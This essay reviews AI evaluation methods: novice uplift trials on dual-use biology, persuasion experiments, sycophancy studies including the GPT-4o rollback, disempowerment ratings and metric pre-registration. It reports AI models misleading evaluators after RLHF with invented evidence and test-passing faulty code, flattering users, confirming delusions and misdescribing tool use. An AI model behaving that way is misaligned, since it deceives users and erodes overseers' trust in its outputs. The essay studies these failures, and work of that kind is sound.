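Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 2% to 6% on one task and from 40% to 44% on another. The risk difference is 4 percentage points on both, or 40 more successes per 1,000 attempts, but the risk ratios are 3 and 1.1. A reader who saw only the ratios would think the model was much more dangerous on the first task, but the differences alone wouldn't show that success there had tripled.

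### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Some used ordinary internet searches, and others could use several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main result, novices with models were "4.16×" more accurate than those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

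That interval seems to be for an *odds ratio*, which isn't the same as a ratio of accuracies. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Multiplying the odds at 5%, which are 0.053, by 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, close to the observed result. Multiplying accuracy itself by 4.16 would give 21%. The gap between the two ratios widens when success is common. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% multiplies accuracy by 1.6 but the odds by 4.

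Novices with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The table shows three of the gains and the exception. Its last two columns are calculated from the published average scores.

| Test | Internet only | With models | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 |
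| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, one coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.9 |

Zhang and colleagues gave every participant in Long-Form Virology the published paper on which the task was based. They suggest that this left less for a model to add, because nobody had to find the paper. They also accidentally left out part of the benchmark's instructions, and some models refused to help, so the lack of a gain is hard to interpret.

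The evidence comes from few people. Ten participants without a science background answered the questions on six of the benchmarks over two months. They alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order, which controls for differences in ability but isn't random assignment. Another 47 people with science and programming backgrounds did the longer tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and each typically completed one task. Some people in both groups had tested language models before, so they may have used the models better than most novices would.

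The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, was an exception, with novices using models scoring 28% and the best model 21%. This exception is less certain because a few participants had found some of the exam's questions online. A model's score is therefore a poor estimate of how well people score with its help, even on the same questions.

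Zhang and colleagues also report that novices using models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison probably favors the novices.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people do physical laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that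 doesn't cause disease, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the primary outcome would be completing all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). In the group with models, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets. Most of the counts are calculated from the published differences and ratios.

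| Outcome | With models (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Risk difference (points) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Micropipetting | 63 | 59 | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 | 14 | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
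| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 8 | 5 | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

RNA quantification has the highest ratio and cell culture has the largest difference, so which task models helped with most depends on the measure. The evidence of a benefit is strongest for cell culture. Participants with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, according to an estimate averaged over the whole study.

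Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% chance of any benefit. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio was 1.32, even though fewer people with AI models had completed it. That estimate is above 1 because the statistical model also uses results from the other tasks, where the group with AI models mostly did better.

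### Two readings of the laboratory result

One reading is that test scores overstate practical help. Experts usually write the test questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In molecular cloning, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and suggested the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show manual technique. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

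Alternatively, the models may have helped, but too few people reached the measured outcome for the trial to show it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the much lower rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and detecting it reliably would have required a far larger trial. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

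The exception was the last step of molecular cloning. More participants with models than without reached each earlier step, but fewer completed the task. With totals of 12 and 14, this difference could easily be chance. Still, it is a reason not to treat progress through the steps as success, because a model might help people start tasks that they still can't finish.

The two readings are compatible. The top of the interval for the core sequence is 6.9 percentage points, well below both the planned increase of 21.6 points and the 15 points that a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted. But a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would be a rise of 6.6 points, just inside the interval. The results therefore count against a large benefit for novices like these, but don't rule out a smaller one that would matter to people worried about rare, catastrophic attacks.

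Some of the shortfall may also come from how people used the models. About 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image. But heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped.

### Why the two results can't be subtracted

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the studies, says that uplift "may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory execution". That is plausible, but the difference between the two studies' results doesn't measure how much help is lost in laboratory work, so they don't show that the fourfold benefit at the computer disappears there.

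Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of answers, while Hong and colleagues counted people who completed a sequence of tasks. An odds ratio for answers and a risk ratio for people are on different scales. The studies also differed in their participants and assignment methods, and the computer tests weren't written to match the laboratory tasks. Any of these differences could produce a gap between the results, even if the models were equally useful in both settings.

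Researchers could measure the loss more directly by randomly assigning novices to work with or without models, then giving everyone both a written test and the matching laboratory task, much as a drug trial can record both a surrogate and survival for each patient. They could then see whether the people whose answers improved also succeeded in the laboratory, and whether the models raised both test scores and laboratory success rates.

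Both studies used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. As of early October 2026, no randomised trial of novices working in a laboratory with 2026 models seems to have been published. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) still relies on the trial by Hong and colleagues. It also cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through a dangerous procedure. That evidence is about the model's accuracy and doesn't show how many novices would succeed by following its guidance.

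### Uplift as a core metric

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that AI developers should make harmful uplift a core safety metric. They say the usual evaluations leave it out. Benchmarks test the model alone, and human raters judge its answers without trying to use them. Red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, usually stop once it produces something harmful and rarely check what a motivated person could have done with a search engine.

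Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Their primary metric is

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people alone

A value of 1 means no uplift. They also define a *synergy ratio*, which divides the performance of people with the model by that of people alone or the model alone, whichever is higher. In the molecular biology test from Zhang and colleagues, the synergy ratio is about 0.5, because novices with models scored about half as well as the leading model alone. An attacker who copied that model's answers would have done better than these novices, so the assisted score can underestimate what a model makes possible.

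A ratio is easy to explain, but it has weaknesses as a primary metric. Vaccaro and colleagues say that it allows comparisons across tasks with different units, including quality scores. But the ratio can depend on where the scale starts. If a judge rates plans from 1 to 5 and a model raises the average from 2 to 4, the ratio is 2. If the judge numbers the same five levels from 0 to 4, the average rises from 1 to 3 and the ratio is 3.

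The ratio U also becomes infinite when nobody succeeds without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability, and say it deserves the highest level of scrutiny. But in a trial the size of the one by Hong and colleagues, U would be infinite if one person succeeded with a model and nobody succeeded without one. If the models made no difference, a lone success would still fall in the group with models about half the time. The risk difference would be only 1.3 percentage points, so reporting it alongside U would make the result much less alarming.

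Earlier evaluations show that the ratio can be unstable. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations, mostly by AI developers, in which people planned attacks, answered questions or did other tasks related to weapons or hacking. Five have published ratios, nine in total, ranging from 0.94 to 2.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 2.1 when Anthropic first tested how well it helped people draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. In a later evaluation of the same kind of task, its ratio was 1.5 and not statistically significant. The sample sizes were small or unreported, so chance may explain the change.

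Vaccaro and colleagues also want evaluators to worry more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm. They recommend choosing the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase, and making the study large enough for a 95% chance of detecting it. If researchers find no significant difference, they should test whether they can rule out an uplift that large.

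The interpretation of the laboratory trial depends on the threshold a developer has set. The interval for the risk ratio on the core sequence ends at 2.62, so the trial is evidence against a fivefold increase but can't rule out a twofold one. A developer who had set the threshold at five could call the result reassuring, while one who had set it at two would have to call it inconclusive.

#### Costs and ethical limits

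Vaccaro and colleagues note that a large human trial can take months to plan, run and analyse, while developers release new models much more often. They propose using past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and running new trials only as spot checks or for models whose predicted uplift is high. This would be much cheaper, but it would again rely on benchmark scores to judge uplift, which the trials were supposed to avoid. A formula based on older models could fail for a new one that scores well in a different way, and there are still very few trials from which to estimate it.

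Testing uplift on a real attack would be unethical, so researchers have to use safe tasks that require similar skills. This makes uplift a proxy too. It is a closer measure of harm than a benchmark score because it includes what people do with the model's answers, but researchers still have to assume that help with the safe task carries over to the dangerous one.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on features such as expertise, equipment and time, then testing whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. Researchers can run this test only on tasks that are safe enough, so they must still extrapolate to the dangerous task.

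The proposed standard of evidence is also unclear. In the main text, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a safe task should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, which requires a correlation above 0.5. In the appendix, they recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25, which would explain only about 6% of the variation and would be a weak basis for deciding that a model is safe to release. They present the scheme as an example that still needs testing.

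Publishing a trial can reveal too much about how to do harm. One proposal is for national AI safety institutes to keep secure records of study plans and review the methods before data collection begins. General guidance on running trials includes *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).

These limits are a reason to use uplift trials selectively. If a benchmark shows that a model lacks the knowledge to help, a trial may add little. When the model has the knowledge, only a test with people can show how much the model helps them.

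### Opinions and donations

Persuasion is easier to study because researchers can measure a harmless version of the behaviour that worries them. A persuasive chatbot could help run a scam or a propaganda campaign. Many researchers measure persuasion by asking people how strongly they agree with a statement before and after a conversation, but people who change their opinion don't necessarily change their behaviour.

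In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured both. They compared AI models with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, using written conversations. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated.

On political issues, the canvassers moved people's opinions by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale, relative to the control group, and the AI models moved them 5.9 points further. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1).

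The AI did better than the canvassers on both measures, so the measures didn't diverge in this comparison. Its effect was nearly twice theirs on opinions and more than three times theirs on donations. But the researchers told the AI to provide information in the experiment on political issues, and to explain what each gift could achieve in the one on donations. The topics and some of the models also differed, so the results don't show whether a chatbot that changes more opinions will also raise more money.

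Some of the same researchers had examined that relationship in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). In two experiments with 14,779 people, they measured how conversations with AI affected opinions and actions, such as signing real petitions and donating to charity. The conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that the effects on opinions and behaviour were correlated. Providing information helped change opinions, but they found no evidence that it helped change actions.

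Changes in opinion and action may be correlated despite the lack of evidence, but a developer should be wary of using opinion surveys to decide which of two chatbots is less likely to manipulate people into acting. The chatbot that changes fewer opinions might get more people to donate. Finding that AI beats human canvassers on both measures wouldn't rule this out, because it doesn't show how two AI systems compare with each other.

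The measured effect also depends on when it is measured. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the effect of AI on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who responded. In the donation experiment, they offered people a new bonus after about four and a half months and could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

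Which result is more relevant depends on the type of harm. A scammer needs to persuade someone only once, so the immediate donation is more relevant than what the person would give months later. For a campaign that tries to change votes well before an election, the later opinion is more relevant. Even the donation is a low-stakes substitute for losing money to a scam, since people were giving part of a £1 bonus to a real charity. It doesn't show whether the same chatbot could persuade them to hand over their savings.

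None of these measures shows whether the AI misled anyone. In the experiments on political opinions, conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Asking participants whether they had been deceived would have revealed little, because the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

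## What users approve and what serves them

People who can't tell when a chatbot has misled them can't mark it down for it. Even so, developers use people's approval to train chatbots and to decide which version to release. They collect ratings, ask people to choose between two answers, and track how often users come back.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious mistake in its sales forecast, and the chatbot calls the plan excellent. The user gives the answer a thumbs-up, which is *immediate approval*, but the answer is wrong, so it fails on *accuracy*. A week later, an accountant finds the mistake, and the user wishes the chatbot had pointed it out. This second opinion, formed with better information, is *considered approval*. If nobody finds the mistake, the user may stay happy with the answer until the business has used up their savings. Only a measure of *later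 welfare*, such as the user's finances after a year, would record the loss.

A chatbot can gain immediate approval by doing worse on the other three. In an invented example, 100 users each submit a plan, and 70 of the plans have serious flaws. When the chatbot praises a plan, 90% of users give a thumbs-up, whether or not the plan is good. When it points out a flaw, 50% do. A chatbot that judges every plan correctly gets 62 thumbs-up, while one that praises every plan gets 90 but misjudges the 70 flawed plans. Researchers call this tendency to put agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy *sycophancy*.

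Continued use is just as ambiguous, because people may return to a chatbot that helps them or to one they have come to depend on.

### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and accuracy on the same outputs. They trained small language models with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly. Wen and colleagues already knew which outputs were right.

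| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before training | Evaluators' error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, votes between chatbots' answers | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. In the second case, evaluators approved 41% of wrong answers before the model's training and 65% afterwards, which is worse than chance. The trained model often supported its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

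The reward for programs was a good proxy for approval. Its correlation with the evaluators' judgements was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. True correctness correlated with those judgements at only 0.49. Imitating the evaluators more closely would therefore not have solved the problem, because the evaluators themselves were missing errors.

The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now far out of date. Evaluators with more time might also have caught more mistakes. The experiment shows that ordinary training can raise approval without improving accuracy, but it doesn't show how often this happens with current models.

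### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because the update had made it too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

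OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs before giving a model to users, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions among a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users. The company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy.

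Some expert testers who had talked with the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update because the test users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

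OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, and to act on qualitative warnings even when A/B tests look good. It planned to let some volunteers try certain updates earlier.

#### Weighing the testers' warning

The favourable numbers were weak evidence against the testers' concern. The offline tests weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, so a flattering model could still score well. The A/B test measured approval, which flattery can raise. Its results also included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training, so a good result partly showed that the training had worked.

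To settle the question, OpenAI needed a measurement whose result would depend on whether the testers were right. For example, it could have given both versions the same flawed business plans and counted how often each praised them.

This case doesn't show how much weight testers' impressions deserve in general, because OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, their unease is a poor reason to stop one. Some of them were also more worried about the model's tone and style, so the warning may look clearer in hindsight than it did at the time.

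Outsiders can't check the company's explanation either, which the company describes as an early assessment. The company changed several things at once and published no test scores with its account, so we can't tell how much the new reward signal contributed. The account also doesn't measure how many users were harmed.

#### Sycophancy measures since the update

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and said it had reduced sycophancy. Wizwand, a benchmark site, lists prevalence scores on its page *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the version that reasons before answering. These second-hand figures come from an offline test, so they don't show how often users encounter sycophancy.

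The claims from 2026 are less specific. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes a statement, with no figure, that the new version improves on sycophancy. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of emotional reliance for users under 18. Emotional reliance is a related risk, but a model can flatter people without encouraging them to depend on it.

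### Ratings of harmful conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that Anthropic's Claude was undermining users' judgement in real conversations. They call this risk *disempowerment potential* and distinguish three forms. A user might form false beliefs about reality, hand over moral judgements to the AI, or leave it to make important personal decisions or write personal messages.

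The main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion, and it appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two severe risks each appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

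More than 95% of the classifier's grades were within one level of a human grade. This standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because a classifier that graded every mild case as moderate would meet it. The screening step also missed just over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. A classifier meant to find users who treated the AI as their master wrongly flagged users who made the AI call them "Master".

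Some users seemed to have already suffered the effects. About 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Another 0.018% showed signs that a user had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures likely lower bounds, since people may not notice the harm or return to report it.

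The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but much lower ratings to those in which they had acted against their values. Ratings may therefore reflect only the harm that users recognise. Long-term satisfaction could have the same weakness, because most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended.

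These results don't prove that users prefer harmful answers. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People may also have been grateful for help at a difficult time. More importantly, Sharma and colleagues studied transcripts and didn't follow the users afterwards, so they didn't measure later welfare. To measure it, researchers would have to contact people again, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their persuasion experiments.

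The people who leave ratings may also change over time. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risk rose during the study, especially from about June 2025. Claude's behaviour may have changed, but users may also have grown more willing to discuss personal problems. If models improve and people have fewer technical failures to complain about, personal conversations will also make up more of the ratings.

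Developers seldom train on raw ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The share of disempowering replies selected changed little as the number of candidates grew. The preference model therefore didn't favour such replies as strongly as the raw ratings suggest users do, but it didn't reliably discourage them either.

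### Difficult tests and everyday use

OpenAI's later work on mental health, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on difficult test conversations. It also estimates how often such subjects come up in ChatGPT, and these two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. The fall in test failures below is calculated from the published scores.

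| Subject | Acceptable in tests, August | Acceptable in tests, October | Fall in test failures | Estimated fall in failures in use | Share of messages with possible signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% | 0.01% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% | 0.03% |

OpenAI tested the model on conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, so the scores don't mean that the August version mishandled 73% of conversations about psychosis or mania in ordinary use. The last column shows how often the subject comes up, not how often the model responds badly. OpenAI reports how far bad responses fell in ordinary use but not how many remained, so readers can't work out how many people received one.

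The choice of test cases also affects the comparison between versions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its tests around cases its existing models handled badly. A new version may do better on these simply because it has different weaknesses. OpenAI makes a similar point about its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra. It expected older models to score worse because the attacks were designed to defeat them.

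Human experts found a smaller improvement than the automated tests showed. Clinicians judged that the October version gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o, though GPT-4o is older than the August version in the table. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so whether some of the remaining responses count as failures depends on who is judging.

Low prevalence also helps explain why an A/B test can miss this kind of harm. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A test with 10,000 users would include about 15 of them, too few to change the average rating much. When OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", designed to help models recognise risks that emerge over time, it found no meaningful user preference for or against them in everyday chats. This suggests that the summaries don't make ordinary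 conversations worse for users, but it can't show whether they protect someone in a crisis.

#### Predicting what happens after release

Difficult tests would still be a good guide to everyday use if failure rates on the tests and in everyday use rose and fell together. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked this with several releases of GPT-5 models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In 13 cases where the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, OpenAI's difficult prompts had predicted the direction of change 7 times, about as often as chance would.

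Their alternative, *deployment simulation*, predicted 12 of the 13. It takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last reply from each, and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counts the failures. Because the conversations are a representative sample of recent use, the failure rate directly forecasts the rate after release.

The forecasts were less impressive as exact figures. In 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, simulation did better than assuming no change from the previous model, but it was no better overall. The worst forecast was for a deception in which the model used a browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They also used the same kind of automated grader before and after release, so even a perfect forecast would predict only what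 the grader counts, including its mistakes.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results from both difficult prompts and a simulation. On the difficult prompts, the GPT-5.6 models performed much like their predecessors in every category except gore. The simulation, which covered only GPT-5.6 Sol, predicted that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that prohibited mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Either change could be due to chance, because OpenAI used a loose threshold for statistical significance and didn't adjust for testing several categories.

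Developers who simulate deployment still need tests designed to provoke the rarest dangerous failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still happen 5,000 times in a billion messages.

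## Choosing the primary metric

Before releasing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI had offline tests, an A/B test and its testers' impressions, and it decided which to trust after seeing all of them. Drug researchers try to avoid that position by choosing a primary metric before they collect any data. The argument for doing the same in AI evaluations has three premises:

1. An evaluation has to support a decision, such as whether the company should connect its assistant to live payments.
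2. If evaluators collect many metrics without ranking them, some will favour whichever decision a person already prefers.
3. If evaluators name one metric in advance, nobody can choose it for its result.

Some evaluations don't need a primary metric because they don't have to support a decision. A team looking for unforeseen failures in a new model, for example, needs to follow whatever it finds. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (US Food and Drug Administration, 1998) similarly lets researchers draw hypotheses from the data in an exploratory trial, but calls for a separate trial, with the hypothesis stated beforehand, to confirm that a drug works.

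Suppose a company tracks ten independent metrics, and a new version of its assistant is no better or worse than the old one. Each metric is then equally likely to rise or fall by chance. All ten will point the same way only about once in 500 comparisons, so both supporters and opponents of a launch will nearly always be able to cite a metric that supports their position.

Counting only statistically significant results doesn't solve this. When there is no real difference, a test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding none. For ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

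1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

or 40%. About half of those false positives would make the new version look better. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) counts only errors in a drug's favour, so its figure for ten endpoints is about 22%. Both figures are lower if the metrics are correlated.

Evaluators could keep all ten metrics and apply a stricter test to each. Testing each at 0.5% instead of 5% brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%. But each metric would need about 70% more cases to have the same chance of detecting a real effect. The company would also have no rule for what to do if refusals improved significantly and transfer calls got significantly worse.

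### What evaluators have to fix in advance

Unless a metric is fully defined, researchers who name it in advance can still choose how to calculate it. The FDA gives the example of mortality, which researchers could measure as the share of patients alive on a particular date or by comparing survival over the whole trial. A researcher who had specified only "mortality" could calculate both and report the more favorable result.

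The laboratory trial of novices shows how much the choice of task and group can matter. The registered primary outcome showed no benefit from AI models. Hong and colleagues analysed everyone they had randomised, and separately the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In the smaller group, 80% of the people with AI models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of the others, a statistically significant difference. Someone free to pick the task and group afterwards could have announced that models help novices in the laboratory.

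After the laboratory work had finished, the researchers changed part of the primary outcome by lowering the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original threshold, citing practical constraints of the experiment. They did this before anyone analysing the results knew which participants had used models, so they couldn't have picked a threshold to favour one group. The FDA considers it almost always unacceptable to redefine a primary outcome once analysts know the group assignments, because the resulting bias is so hard to assess. AI evaluators can guard against this bias by hiding which version of a model produced each output until they have settled the scoring rules.

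*Outcome switching* means changing a trial's outcomes after the trial has begun. In a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, the protocol named two primary outcomes and six secondary ones, and the drug did no better than a placebo on any of the eight. After an initial look at the data, the researchers added 19 outcomes, four of which favoured the drug. For years, the drug's maker marketed it for children and teenagers based on this trial.

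*Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that trials with altered primary outcomes were more likely to report a statistically significant one. This association doesn't prove that researchers changed the outcomes because of their results, since some trials change them for practical reasons.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, and a smaller share of the later trials did. Advance registration may partly explain the drop, since the American trial registry opened in 2000, but the treatments tested and patients' ordinary care may also have changed.

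### If the chosen metric diverges

Choosing one metric in advance can also commit a company to the wrong one. If the company had named the refusal rate as its primary metric, the retrained assistant would have passed with 90 refusals per 100 requests, even though it made 25 improper transfer calls. On this view, a company that tracks several metrics and uses its judgement is safer than one that commits to a proxy.

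That is a good argument against choosing the refusal rate, but it doesn't justify leaving the choice until after the results are in. The company has at least three ways to commit in advance without relying on a doubtful proxy:

- It can choose a closer measure, such as payments that go through in a replica of the payment system.
- It can choose *co-primary metrics*, two or more primary metrics that must all meet their thresholds. An assistant that refused more often but also made more transfer calls would then fail.
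- It can keep the proxy and limit the claim. A high refusal rate could support the statement that the assistant's replies discourage improper requests, which is useful when writing guidance for staff. It wouldn't support connecting the assistant to live payments.

Co-primary metrics don't create extra chances of a false success, because a study must show success on every one, but they make a real success easier to miss. In an FDA example, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on each of two independent endpoints, so its chance of detecting both is only 64%. Raising that to about 80% requires enough patients for a 90% chance on each.

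Naming a primary metric also doesn't stop the company from acting on a danger it didn't expect. If the assistant passed its test but emailed account details to strangers during it, the company should delay the launch and investigate. The commitment is meant to keep the company from approving a version that failed on the primary metric because it did well on a secondary one.

### Closer measures need more cases

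The measure closest to harm is often the hardest to use because it counts rare events. The FDA allows for this in some cancer trials, where the primary outcome is how long patients live before their disease gets worse, and overall survival is secondary. An effect on the disease often appears earlier, and later treatments can obscure an effect on survival. But slowing the disease is valuable in itself, while a written refusal has little value if the transfer goes through anyway, so the case for choosing a more frequent outcome that is further from harm is weaker for the assistant.

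To compare two groups with success rates p₁ and p₂, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the laboratory trial, detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% success rate would take roughly 320 people per group, but the trial had about 77. Hong and colleagues had calculated that about 75 per group would be enough because they expected much higher success rates.

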